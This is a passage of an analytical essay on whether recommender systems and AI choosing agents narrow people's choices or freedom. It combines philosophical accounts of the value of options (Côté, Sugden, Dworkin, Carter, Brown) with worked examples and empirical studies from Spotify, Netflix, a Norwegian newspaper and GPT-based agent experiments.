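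A system can shape a person's preferences without removing any options. Sun describes how shopping platforms increase sales by exploiting people's cognitive biases, arranging the page to draw the eye, and creating artificial scarcity with time-limited offers. These methods work less well on an agent that compares products by their specifications, but Sun warns that sellers may doctor the specifications instead.

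Effective freedom doesn't capture this kind of influence, because it ignores how one of the preferences on its list becomes the person's own. Foster notes that nature, the person herself or her mother could determine which one does, and that who or what determines it may affect the process aspect of her freedom. A film service could therefore improve its recommendations by changing what a viewer wants, without getting better at predicting it. If it got her into the habit of wanting a comedy every evening, it could recommend one each time and always be right. As with Jill and the chieftain, she would have lost nothing by her own preferences.

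An agent that acts for the viewer chooses in her place, as Jill's official did. But unlike Jill, the viewer appointed the agent and can dismiss it. Delegating a decision is one way of using a decision right, and people delegate to friends and waiters without feeling wronged.

But her permission may not cover everything the agent decides. In Sun's example, someone tells an agent to buy a reliable laptop for work. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews, even though the buyer also cares about weight, looks and brand. She authorised the purchase but had no chance to decide how much a lighter laptop was worth to her.

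### The film in 500th place

Under the rules for ranking menus, an option is either on the menu or off it, so the last film in a ranked list of 500 is as much an option as the first. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, the philosopher Nicolas Côté (2021) argues that there are degrees in between. He grades each option's accessibility from 0 to 1, as the chance that a person would succeed in choosing it if she intended to. He then adds up the grades to measure the size of the menu.

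Côté developed the idea to deal with weakness of will. Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on one of three kinds of work or go out drinking, and both have resolved to work. Regina keeps her resolutions, but Willy nearly always gives in. Each has four options on a plain count, but if Willy's grades are 1 for drinking and, say, 0.2 for each kind of work, his total is only 1.6. Taking away the drinking could even make him freer, because his total would rise to 2.7 if each kind of work then had a grade of 0.9.

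*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version of the argument, points out that the grades have to differ from person to person, and that they can reflect money and other resources as well as willpower. They can also reflect knowledge. Côté discusses someone who wakes up in a padlocked room and doesn't know the combination. She can leave by entering the right numbers, but she has little chance of finding them, so leaving is available to her but hardly accessible.

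A film ranked 500th can be like the way out of that room. If the viewer knows its title and the service has a search box, its accessibility is close to 1, whatever its rank. If she has never heard of it, she can't set out to choose it, so we have to extend Côté's definition. We can ask how likely she is to reach the film if she looks for something she would love and this is the only such film. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each title she passes.

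| Place in the list | Chance that she reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100% |
| 10th | 91% |
| 100th | 37% |
| 500th | 0.7% |

The grades of all 500 films add up to about 99. The total would never exceed 100, no matter how many more films the service added at the bottom.

Accessibility depends on a person's chance of success, not on the effort required. If a viewer is patient enough to reach the end of the list every time, every film has an accessibility grade of 1 for her, even if getting there takes all evening. On Côté's view, losing the evening makes her worse off but doesn't reduce her freedom.

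The total of the grades also doesn't reflect the order of the films. If the last film moves to the top, it becomes much more accessible and every other film becomes slightly less so, but the total stays at 99. Côté describes a similar effect in a cafeteria that makes its unhealthy food less prominent. The healthy food becomes easier to pick, so the overall effect on freedom could be "a wash". The total therefore shows how little a very long list adds, but not whether the viewer would want the films near the top.

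Côté's definition works better when a system treats people differently. He imagines an enemy who reads his mind and blocks whatever he intends to do. At any moment most of his options are open, so on average he seems to have plenty, but he can do almost nothing he sets out to do. A shop would create the same situation if it hid its cheapest laptop only from people looking for a cheap one, since most customers could still find it.

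### Choosing on the night or following the system

The example of the evening with three films lets us compare choosing with following a recommendation. Suppose the system tries to pick what the viewer will enjoy, and identifies her mood correctly with the same probability q whether she is tired or alert. It plays the comedy if it classifies her as tired and the documentary if it classifies her as alert.

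A correct reading gets her a film worth 10. A wrong one gets her the documentary on a tired evening, which is worth 4, or the comedy on an alert evening, which is worth 5. Following the system is therefore worth

10q + (1 − q)(0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5) = 4.4 + 5.6q.

If the comedy played every evening, she would get 8 without any reading of her mood. The readings are useful only if 4.4 + 5.6q is more than 8, so q must be above about 0.64. Below that, the system should ignore them and always play the comedy. It should never play the thriller, because one of the other two films is always a better guess, however uncertain her mood is.

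When q is 0.9, following the system is worth 9.44, while picking from all three films on the night is worth 10. The 0.56 difference comes from the one evening in ten when the system predicts her choice wrongly.

She loses less when the system leaves part of the choice to her. The next table compares the four degrees when q is 0.9. It ignores the effort of choosing, except that it deducts 1 when she changes a default.

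| What the system does | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|
| Reorders the three films | 10 |
| Shortlists the comedy and the documentary | 10 |
| Shortlists the two films with the highest scores that evening | 9.68 |
| Starts a film that she can change | 9.9 |
| Plays a film that she can't change | 9.44 |

The thriller ranks second whichever mood the system predicts, so the second shortlist always includes it. This reduces her loss when the prediction is wrong, since the thriller is worth 6 to her when she is tired and 8 when she is alert. But the first shortlist does better without predicting her mood. With the default, she loses only 0.1 on average, as long as she notices when the film is wrong for her and bothers to change it.

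Choosing also takes effort, and she may value it for its own sake. If c is the cost of deciding and v is the intrinsic value of choice, choosing on the night is worth 10 − c + v. With q above 0.64, this beats following the system when

c − v < 5.6(1 − q).

| Cost of deciding (c) | Intrinsic value (v) | Value of choosing | Better when q = 0.9 | Better when q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 9.7 | Choosing | System |
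| 1 | 0 | 9 | System | System |
| 1 | 0.7 | 9.7 | Choosing | System |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10.2 | Choosing | Choosing |

If choosing is worth more to her than the effort it takes, no system, however accurate, can leave her better off than choosing for herself. If the effort is greater, a sufficiently accurate system will leave her better off. If c exceeds v by more than 2, she would be better off watching the comedy every evening than choosing, even without a system.

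A realistic value for v is hard to know. In the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, the right to choose was worth on average about 5 percent of the stakes, which here would be about 0.5. With a v of 0.5 and a q of 0.9, she should choose for herself as long as the burden of deciding is less than 1.06. But many participants would have paid nothing for the right to choose, or would have paid to avoid choosing.

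The calculation also favors the viewer, because it assumes that she always knows her own mood and what each film is like. If she picks the right film with probability r in either mood, choosing gives her 4.4 + 5.6r before counting effort and intrinsic value, and the system gets her better films whenever q is greater than r. She probably picks better than the system from three familiar films, but the system may well pick better from thousands she has never heard of.

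### What has the viewer lost?

The next table shows the viewer's loss under three of the ranking rules, compared with having all three films. In the last two columns, the system leaves her with one film.

| Rule | Comedy and documentary remain | Only the right film remains | Only the wrong film remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility, judged on the night | Nothing | Nothing | 6 if tired, 5 if alert |
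| Counting | One film | Two films | Two films |
| Effective freedom, if she might be tired or alert | Nothing | Some freedom | Some freedom |

Suppose a recommender system picks one of three films for a viewer. If we value her options by the best film among them, as indirect utility does, she loses something only when the system picks the wrong film. If we count her options, she loses two films even when the system picks the right one. If we weight each film by how easily she can reach it, the loss is smaller when she can still get to the other two with some trouble.

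Whether the system reduces her effective freedom depends on why both moods are on the list. If they are there only because she might be in either, a system that reads her mood perfectly removes one of them, and offering the right film alone gives her as much effective freedom as offering all three. If the list contains the preferences that a reasonable person could have, both moods stay on it. Removing the documentary on a tired evening then takes away some of her freedom, even though the system is right that she would not have watched it.

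Like other rankings of menus, these rules do not depend on who does the choosing. If all three films stay available and an agent picks one for the viewer, she has lost nothing under any of these rules, even if somebody else imposed the agent on her.

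## Do recommenders and AI agents narrow what people choose?

The rules for ranking menus compare the options people have, but most researchers who study recommenders look at what people chose, because platforms record it. They ask whether those choices get narrower when a system does more of the choosing.

A person's choices can be narrow because they are all alike or because they are the same as everybody else's. Below, "variety" means how much a person's choices differ from one another, and "distinctiveness" means how much they differ from other people's.

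*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how a recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. Four users each consume a different item from A, B, C and D. A recommender then gets all four to consume both A and B. The reverse can also happen, if four people who each used to consume all four items settle on a different one each.

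Many studies measure only how concentrated consumption is across all people combined. A common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of each item's squared share of the total. In the example of Holtz and colleagues, it rises from 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 as consumption shifts from four equally popular items to two. In the reverse case, every person's choices narrow but the index stays at 0.25.

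### From best-sellers to podcasts

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used mathematical models and simulations to show how recommenders can make popular products more popular. Common recommenders rely on past sales and ratings, so they can't recommend a product with little history, even if people would like it. They may help each customer discover new products while leading many customers to the same ones.

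Later evidence from music was mixed. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people listen to a wider range of music after adopting Spotify, which by itself makes them more likely to overlap with other listeners. After adjusting for this, their listening became less similar to other people's. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that people's listening was more varied when they picked the music than when an algorithm did. But they didn't assign people to either method, and people may well choose the algorithm when they already want less variety, such as a few hours of quiet piano music.

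Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Half saw ten podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country, and the other half saw ten that a model had picked based on the music they listened to. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played by 29 percent. It also reduced the variety of podcasts the average listener played by 11.5 percent, although variety across the whole group rose by 6 percent.

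That last figure may not mean that anyone's listening narrowed. It leaves out people who played nothing, and personalisation brought in many listeners who would otherwise have played nothing. These newcomers played about 1.5 podcasts each, and someone who plays only one usually has no variety by this measure. Adding them lowers the average even if nobody else's listening changes. Holtz and colleagues say the figure isn't causal.

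### Better personalisation at Netflix and a newspaper

The largest recent experiment suggests that better recommendations can spread out people's viewing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix made in that time.

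With the improved system, the concentration index fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and by 1.2 percent for plays. The most popular 5 percent of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones. The least popular half gained very little, probably because too few people watch those titles for the system to predict who would like them. People also played 1.2 percent more distinct titles, although their total plays rose by only 0.6 percent.

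All the researchers worked for Netflix. The effects are small, as one would expect from two months of routine improvements. Counting titles also ignores how similar they are, just as the counting rule ignores how similar the options on a menu are.

Whether a recommender narrows what people choose depends largely on what it is compared with. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the viewing of two million US Netflix users and estimated what those users would have watched under other systems.

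| Replacement for Netflix's system | Change in concentration | Change in viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular titles for everyone | +42.5% | −12% |
| An older form of personalisation | +37.5% | −4% |
| Random titles | −2.5% | −16% |

The older method concentrated viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits, so personalising recommendations doesn't by itself spread viewing out. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of that method, which may exaggerate the difference. Random recommendations would reduce concentration only slightly, and people would watch much less.

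*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2025) describes a test of a milder form of personalisation on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten over the winter of 2023–24. Editors kept control of the top stories, and a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20 percent of the score that ranked most of the others. Popular articles' share of clicks fell from 87.6 to 84.0 percent, and clicks spread slightly more evenly across sections such as sport and culture.

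The section figures pool all the readers, so they don't show whether any one reader's choices became more varied. If half the readers clicked only on sport and the other half only on politics, the pooled clicks would look balanced. Readers with personalised rankings saw about 12 percent fewer articles each, but as a group they saw more different articles per day (245 instead of 142). Holzleitner and colleagues count the reduced scrolling as a benefit, because readers clicked slightly more articles with less effort.

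In the experiments at Spotify, Netflix and Aftenposten, everybody had some kind of recommender or automatic ranking. The results are good evidence about what more or better personalisation does, but not about how varied people's choices would be if they had to find everything themselves.

### When the system learns from its own recommendations

Two months may also be too short to test the common worry that a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. If it rarely shows the viewer documentaries, she rarely watches them, and the system treats this as evidence that she doesn't like them.

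Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found evidence of such a loop in a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling them to do so. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75 percent and was still higher weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that many users liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, because it had shown them too few to measure their interest. Once the campaign showed them such videos, their responses changed what the system recommended afterwards. If this is right, the lack of celebrity videos in these users' records was weak evidence of what they wanted.

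*The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates two years of such loops, using data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. The simulated users take a recommended item with a fixed probability, from 0 to 100 percent, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains every month on the resulting choices.

Every group's consumption became less even over time. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more even consumption than those who relied less, especially of music. On Amazon, the same reliance usually concentrated sales on fewer products. This combination resembles Fleder and Hosanagar's result, but the paper concludes that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion.

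The conclusion seems too strong, because consumption became more uneven at a similar rate among users who never took a recommendation, and the recommender can't have caused that. Part of the decline in evenness may come from the rule for how simulated users choose on their own, which draws 40 percent of their candidates from the things they have consumed most and another 40 percent from what is popular with everyone.

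The measure, a Gini coefficient, may add to it. The coefficient is 0 when a person has consumed each item in her history equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. Suppose a listener plays one old favourite and one new song every month. Her habits never change, but the favourite's play count grows while each new song's stays at one, so her score rises from 0 after one month to 0.46 after 24. Someone who has only ever played one song scores 0, the same as a listener who plays many songs equally often.

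### Letting an AI agent pick

An AI agent could narrow people's choices more than a recommender does, because people don't have to accept each of its suggestions. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025, since revised) tested this in *The Basic B**** Effect*. The title comes from a journalist who let AI make her decisions for a while and complained that it was turning her into a "Basic B".

In their first study, Matz and colleagues used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans, including 110 pages that each person followed. They set ten of each person's pages aside and randomly paired the other 100, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. They compared a generic agent, which was given no information about the person, with a personalised agent, which was given the person's age, sex, the ten pages set aside and a 20-line description based on their Facebook posts.

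A page counted as distinctive if few people in the data followed it. For example, Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69. Matz and colleagues measured variety by topic and by how much the pages differed in the typical personality of their followers. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the agents' picks and a random pick from each pair.

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Variety of followers' personalities |
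|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |

Both agents favoured popular pages, the generic one more strongly. The personalised agent reduced the variety of topics most. These effects are fairly small. Matz and colleagues dropped about 16 percent of the pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, didn't give a usable answer.

The comparison with random picks is a bigger problem. The person already followed both pages in every pair, so the data don't show which one she would have picked. Matz and colleagues used a random pick in place of her choice, but almost anyone with a preference will pick a narrower set than random selection would.

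Suppose 60 percent of a person's pages are about music and 40 percent are about sport, and she likes music slightly better. If a coin toss decides between two random pages, the proportions stay at 60 to 40. If she chooses for herself, she picks sport only when both pages are about sport, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of pairs. On the scale that Matz and colleagues use for topics, where 0 means a single topic and 1 a perfectly even spread, the coin's choices score 0.97 and hers score 0.63. An agent that knew her taste perfectly would also score 0.63. Compared with the coin, it would seem to narrow her choices, even though it chose the same topics she would have chosen. So the first study shows that agents choose less evenly than chance, but it can't show that they choose less evenly than people.

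### Picking films, books and podcasts

The second study, by Matz and colleagues, compared agents' choices with those of real people. In it, 348 people browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each. Some people saw the titles in random order, some in an order meant to appeal to a general audience, and the rest in a personalised order. Agents based on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, then picked the same number of titles from the same catalogues.

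The order of the titles made no significant difference to how varied people's picks were. Its only effect on distinctiveness was that people with the personalised order picked slightly more popular titles than people with the random one. Letting an agent pick made much more difference. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, a very large difference.

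This suggests that it matters a lot whether a system arranges the options or chooses among them. But the catalogue was small enough to browse in full, and everyone had to find at least ten titles. In Côté's terms, the order changed a film's prominence but hardly affected its accessibility. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, and around 80 percent of viewing there comes from recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues. The order probably matters much more when most people never get past the first few rows.

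The other surprise is that the personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than people's own, by 0.74 standard deviations. This agent worked from a description of each person based on her past conversations with ChatGPT. The result doesn't fit the claim in the paper's subtitle that AI agents reduce both the distinctiveness and the diversity of people's choices. The generic agent doesn't quite fit it either, since its picks were more varied than people's own. Matz and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that each agent reduced one and not the other.

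However, the study measured distinctiveness by popularity with the general public, and an unpopular film isn't necessarily a personal choice. If the agent had recommended the same obscure documentary to all 348 people, all would have scored as distinctive. Measuring how much the agents' lists overlapped would be more informative. There is also little sign that the agent's unusual picks went to people with unusual taste, since people who made distinctive choices themselves were generally no more likely to get distinctive ones from an agent that knew them only through their conversations.

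Matz and colleagues also varied what the agent knew and whether it picked all the titles at once or one at a time. The table shows how each agent's picks differed from people's own, again in standard deviations. Differences smaller than 0.1 are not statistically significant.

| What the agent knew | How it picked | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
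| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Description from chats | All at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Description from chats | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| The person's own picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| The person's own picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Both | All at once | +0.69 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

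Variety fell in every case when the agent picked one item at a time. An agent that draws up a list of twelve films can balance the list, but one that looks for the single best film twelve times has no reason to vary its picks. Variety fell most when the agent knew the person's own picks from the same catalogue. In that case, each of the agent's new picks went into the record it used for the next, so it was partly learning from itself, much as a recommender does.

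These are probably the most realistic results in the study, because people who ask an agent for a film usually want one for tonight. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people drew up their lists in one sitting, and agents given a person's picks could choose only from the films that person hadn't picked.

When the agent that was given only a person's own picks picked one at a time, its picks went from slightly less distinctive than people's to clearly more distinctive, although Matz and colleagues write as if picking this way always made the picks less distinctive.

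How similar people's choices become will also depend on how many of them use the same model. Matz and colleagues tested only OpenAI's. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) compares shopping agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that they chose very different mixes of purchases from the same products. People with different agents may therefore keep buying different things, for reasons unrelated to their tastes. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's and can concentrate on a few products, and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially. Many customers could therefore switch brands at once even though their preferences hadn't changed.

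### A narrow record and a loss of freedom

Even if these effects are all real, a narrower record isn't enough to show that someone is less free. A viewer who knows all three films and can easily play any of them still has all her options, even if she watches the comedy every evening because she likes it best.

People can also lose freedom without their records getting narrower. In Sen's example, a record of Rima's evenings would look the same whether she went out by choice or under orders. A record can even become more varied as a person's freedom shrinks. When the generic agent in the second study picked everything at once, it produced more varied lists than people did, although it had no information about them. If people had to watch its picks, their viewing would be more varied than before, but they would have no choice in it.

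The record matters more directly for one of Mill's arguments, that letting individuals choose keeps society diverse, because this benefit depends on what people actually do. If everyone's agent picks the same few films, society loses some diversity even if no viewer has lost an option. Detecting that loss requires comparing different people's choices, since neither the popularity of their picks nor the variety of each person's list measures how alike those choices are.

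It would help to know why an individual's viewing record is narrow. The sleep campaign suggests a way to investigate. The service could make a neglected kind of film prominent for a few weeks and see whether she starts watching it. If she doesn't, the narrow record probably reflects her taste. If she does, she may have already wanted such films but had trouble finding them, which is how Luo and colleagues interpret their result. Or she may have come to like them because the service kept showing them to her, and her viewing record would look the same either way.

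## If the recommendation is good, has anything of value been lost?

A defender of recommenders can argue that a viewer who gets the right film has lost nothing:

1. A menu is worth exactly as much as its best option.
2. The system gives her that option.
3. So she is no worse off than if she had picked from the whole menu, and she has saved herself the effort.

The argument also relies on an unstated premise that it makes no difference who chooses. Sen's example of Rima, whom the guardians order to go out when she was going out anyway, is a reason to doubt this. Whether a system finds the best option is largely a factual question, but deciding whether anything else matters is largely a value judgment.

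### Is the recommended option the best one?

The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that social media recommenders can't tell what their users want on reflection. He uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as her wish to be free of the craving. Brown thinks being authentic partly means acting on the desires one endorses.

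Suppose someone scrolls past one video and then watches another for twelve seconds. Brown lists several explanations, all of which would leave the same record. She may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time but find them hard to ignore. She may have watched in anger, or stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking to her.

Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

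Score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

Here P stands for a predicted probability. In this invented example, viewing time is in minutes and the terms for fake accounts and low-quality news are zero:

| | Cooking lesson she is glad she saw | Quarrel she regrets watching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 20% | 5% |
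| Chance that she comments | 2% | 15% |
| Chance that she shares it | 1% | 5% |
| Expected viewing time | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it is clickbait | 0% | 10% |
| Score | 1.56 | 2.00 |

The quarrel ranks higher even after the penalty for clickbait.

Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set such limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The experiment didn't isolate recommendations, but it suggests that many people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want.

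A defender can reply that this is a reason to build better recommenders, since a system could aim for what people endorse. But it isn't obvious that second-order desires should always take priority. If the viewer wishes she liked documentaries only because she wants to impress her friends, her enjoyment of comedies is arguably more her own than that wish.

Sugden raises the more basic problem that there may be no best option to recommend. Suppose the viewer picks whichever film is at the top of the list. If the system puts the comedy there and predicts that she'll choose it, the prediction comes true because of the order, and we can't say that she really wanted the comedy.

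Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, argued that people's opportunities matter even if their preferences are incoherent. He defended this view in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a later reply to the economist Christian Schubert, arguing that each person has an interest in being able to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when she faces a choice. He compares the consumer to a sovereign, who says what she wants and has others carry it out, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight they deserve. She needs no good reason for what she wants, and she may want something else tomorrow.

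How much is this opportunity worth to someone whose choices depend on the order of a list? *Taking psychology seriously*, a response based on self-determination theory, calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but says it takes too little from psychology. Sugden answers that a person sees her future preferences as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't choose them now. The disagreement is about whether to judge someone's interests by what she can get or by how well her life goes, so more data about preferences wouldn't resolve it.

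Sugden's view counts against removing films because a system predicts that she won't want them. It doesn't count against a system that only reorders the films, since she can still have any of them.

### When options are a burden

The premise that a menu is worth as much as its best option may also overstate a menu's value. In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the common assumption that an extra option can't hurt because nobody has to take it. Comparing options takes time and effort. Having them also makes a person responsible for what happens, even when she turns them down.

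One of Dworkin's examples is prenatal testing, which Michael Green discusses in *Dworkin on Choice*, his notes for a class at Pomona College. Before such tests existed, parents didn't decide whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. Once they can test for it and end the pregnancy, continuing the pregnancy is also a decision, and many people find it terrifying. Green's class thought of two further drawbacks: other people may press the parents in either direction, and society may feel less obliged to help with a child whose parents could have decided otherwise.

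These drawbacks count against the view that more choice is always better. They also mean that someone who is given only her best option may be better off than someone who has to pick it from a menu, as with the students who imagined deciding whether to end a baby's life support.

However, an AI agent may not remove this kind of burden. Dworkin's parents would have been spared the decision if the option had never existed, but a person who delegates still has all her options and could have chosen for herself. If an agent picks her health insurance and the policy doesn't cover an operation, her family may ask why she didn't read it herself. The agent has saved her some work, but she is still responsible for the choice. For choices like which film to watch, where the work is most of the burden, saving her that work may be all the help she needs.

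### Options that nobody would have found

Perhaps the best defence of recommenders is that they add options. A film listed 500th is hardly available to a viewer who tends to give up on long lists, and moving it to 10th can make it easy to find. It would be odd to say the system has taken the rest of the catalogue from her if she would never have found most of it. It is fairer to compare what the system shows her with what she would have found by herself or with other help.

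Brown describes a case where much more was at stake. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown thinks authenticity also requires self-understanding. People often learn about themselves from friends and relatives, and he argues that they can do so from recommendations too.

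The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who look to algorithms to find out what they think or feel are giving up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the objection applies only to people who accept the algorithm's verdict without reflection. House treated the recommendations as raising a question, which she then answered for herself.

Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose social media feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives to become less like one. But the system may have shown her the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. If so, she would have distanced herself from her family to fight a tendency she didn't have.

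Nitzberg, Groth and Esposito (2017), in *AI isn't just compromising our privacy—it can limit our choices, too*, worry that recommenders discourage people from changing. They argue that because these systems predict from past behaviour, people keep getting more of what they already liked and have less chance to become what they hope to be. They imagine someone who watches films from the 1930s, enjoys swing dancing, has nearly paid off her mortgage and buys deluxe birdseed. An algorithm may group her with retired baby boomers, so she hears a lot from cruise lines and never gets a recommendation for Ed Sheeran. In time, she stops imagining the alternatives she doesn't see.

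House's experience is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since recommendations based on her past behaviour helped her to change. They could do so because recommenders also learn from other people, including some who started with similar habits and moved on to something new. But the worry seems right about changes that a person has decided on but not yet begun. If someone has watched comedies for ten years and decides this morning to learn some history, her viewing record doesn't yet reflect that decision.

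Nitzberg and colleagues wrote an opinion piece without measurements, and later evidence on whether recommenders narrow people's choices is mixed. People also repeat their choices without an algorithm. So we don't yet know how often recommenders hold people back. Whether it is bad for a contented person to stay as she is depends on how much one values change.

Brown points out a tension between his two aims. A system that played only what House asked for would follow her stated wishes more closely, but she would probably never have asked for the playlist that made her think.

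### Can people freely hand over a choice?

Someone who can choose for herself or have an expert choose has one more option than someone who must choose for herself. A viewer who appoints an agent is therefore still using her decision right. This defence works only if she knows roughly what she is agreeing to and can change her mind.

A viewer who thinks a service picks films she'll enjoy, when it picks those she'll watch longest, has not agreed to what it does. Del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, analyse autonomy as competence and authenticity, which helps to show what else can go wrong. Competence is, roughly, the ability to make the decision, and authenticity is whether the decision reflects one's own values. A person who sincerely wants an agent to manage her savings but can't judge its work falls short on competence.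 Another may understand her film service perfectly but want a comedy every evening only because the service got her used to them. Her problem, if she has one, is authenticity. Their study is conceptual, so it can help designers decide what to protect but can't show how often recommenders cause either problem.

Sugden attaches great importance to being able to take back a decision one has delegated. His ideal "responsible agent" has no wish to restrict her own future options, and his formal model gives no value to opportunities to do so. So appointing an AI agent is harmless as long as she can overrule it whenever she likes. An agent she couldn't overrule would reduce her opportunities, even if she had asked for one.

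Schubert objected that people can have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. A viewer might want an agent that won't play a fourth episode, even if she begs. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints, for example to resist addictive products, but he considers these cases exceptional. He also doubts that markets can reliably provide the constraints, because companies will sell ways around them too. The experiment with phone limits suggests that the wish to restrict oneself may be fairly common, at least for phone use.

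A person may also keep the right to take back a decision but lose the ability to make it well, much as Mill feared. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that people learn to deliberate by deliberating, so technology that replaces their judgement could leave them formally in charge without the habits they need. But it also notes that pilots still know how to fly although the autopilot does much of the flying, and that people who no longer make each decision can still set the rules and review difficult cases. Pilots are required to keep practising, however, and people who delegate their choice of insurance are not. Whether people lose these skills is an empirical question, and the loss would hardly matter for choosing films.

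Dworkin's argument also gives people who dislike agents a reason to object to them, even if they can choose not to use one. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, since they can always decline to use it. According to an earlier set of Green's class notes, *Dworkin on choice* (2012), Dworkin answered that a person can reasonably object to a liberty she never uses, because everyone else gets it too. If most diners had agents that booked restaurant tables the moment they became available, someone who enjoyed phoning around would find few tables left.

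### What happens to the time people save?

A viewer who spends ten minutes every evening choosing a film spends about 61 hours a year on it. If she left the choice to an agent, she could use that time to look for a better job, so giving up small choices might let her make large ones more carefully. The Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

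It also gives a reason to doubt that the time saved goes to larger choices. It estimates that recommenders steer about a fifth of people's waking lives, assuming that people spend five hours a day on social media, video and music and that recommendations guide two-thirds of that time. If a service saves a viewer ten minutes of browsing but keeps her watching twenty minutes longer than she would like, she has less time for everything else.

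Whether people get to keep the time a recommender saves them is a factual question, and the answer probably varies. A company that earns more when people watch more has little reason to leave them with free time, while an agent that books a dentist's appointment has no obvious way to fill the time it saves.

### Is freedom valuable apart from what one does with it?

Following Ian Carter's 1999 work, philosophers distinguish the specific value of a freedom from its non-specific value. Michael Garnett explains that the specific value is the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street, while the non-specific value is the value of freedom simply as freedom. The no-loss argument is based only on the specific value of the best option.

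Carter compares freedom to money. People value money for the things they plan to buy, but also because it will let them satisfy whatever desires they turn out to have. If someone took a woman's savings and gave her everything on her current shopping list in exchange, she would have good reason to complain. Similarly, a viewer who loses access to every film except the one she most wants to watch tonight has lost something, even though she can still watch that film.

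A defender of recommenders can reply that this value, like the value of flexibility in Kreps's model, depends on ignorance. We need money because we don't know what we'll want or what will happen to us. If a system could predict all of the woman's future desires and would satisfy each one as it arose, she would have little use for her savings.

The reply is sound, but the system would have to predict more than what a person wants now and the probability of each mood she might be in, because some of her future desires will depend on experiences she hasn't had and on things nobody has invented yet. A system may predict well enough to choose a film for one evening, but a career may shape her life for decades, and it is hard to see how any prediction could replace the ability to change course.

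How well systems can predict people's wants and how much people change are factual questions. But the comparison with money can't show that freedom would still be valuable to someone whose future desires were all known and certain to be satisfied. Anyone who believes that it would be has to think freedom has intrinsic value.

### Who is living the life?

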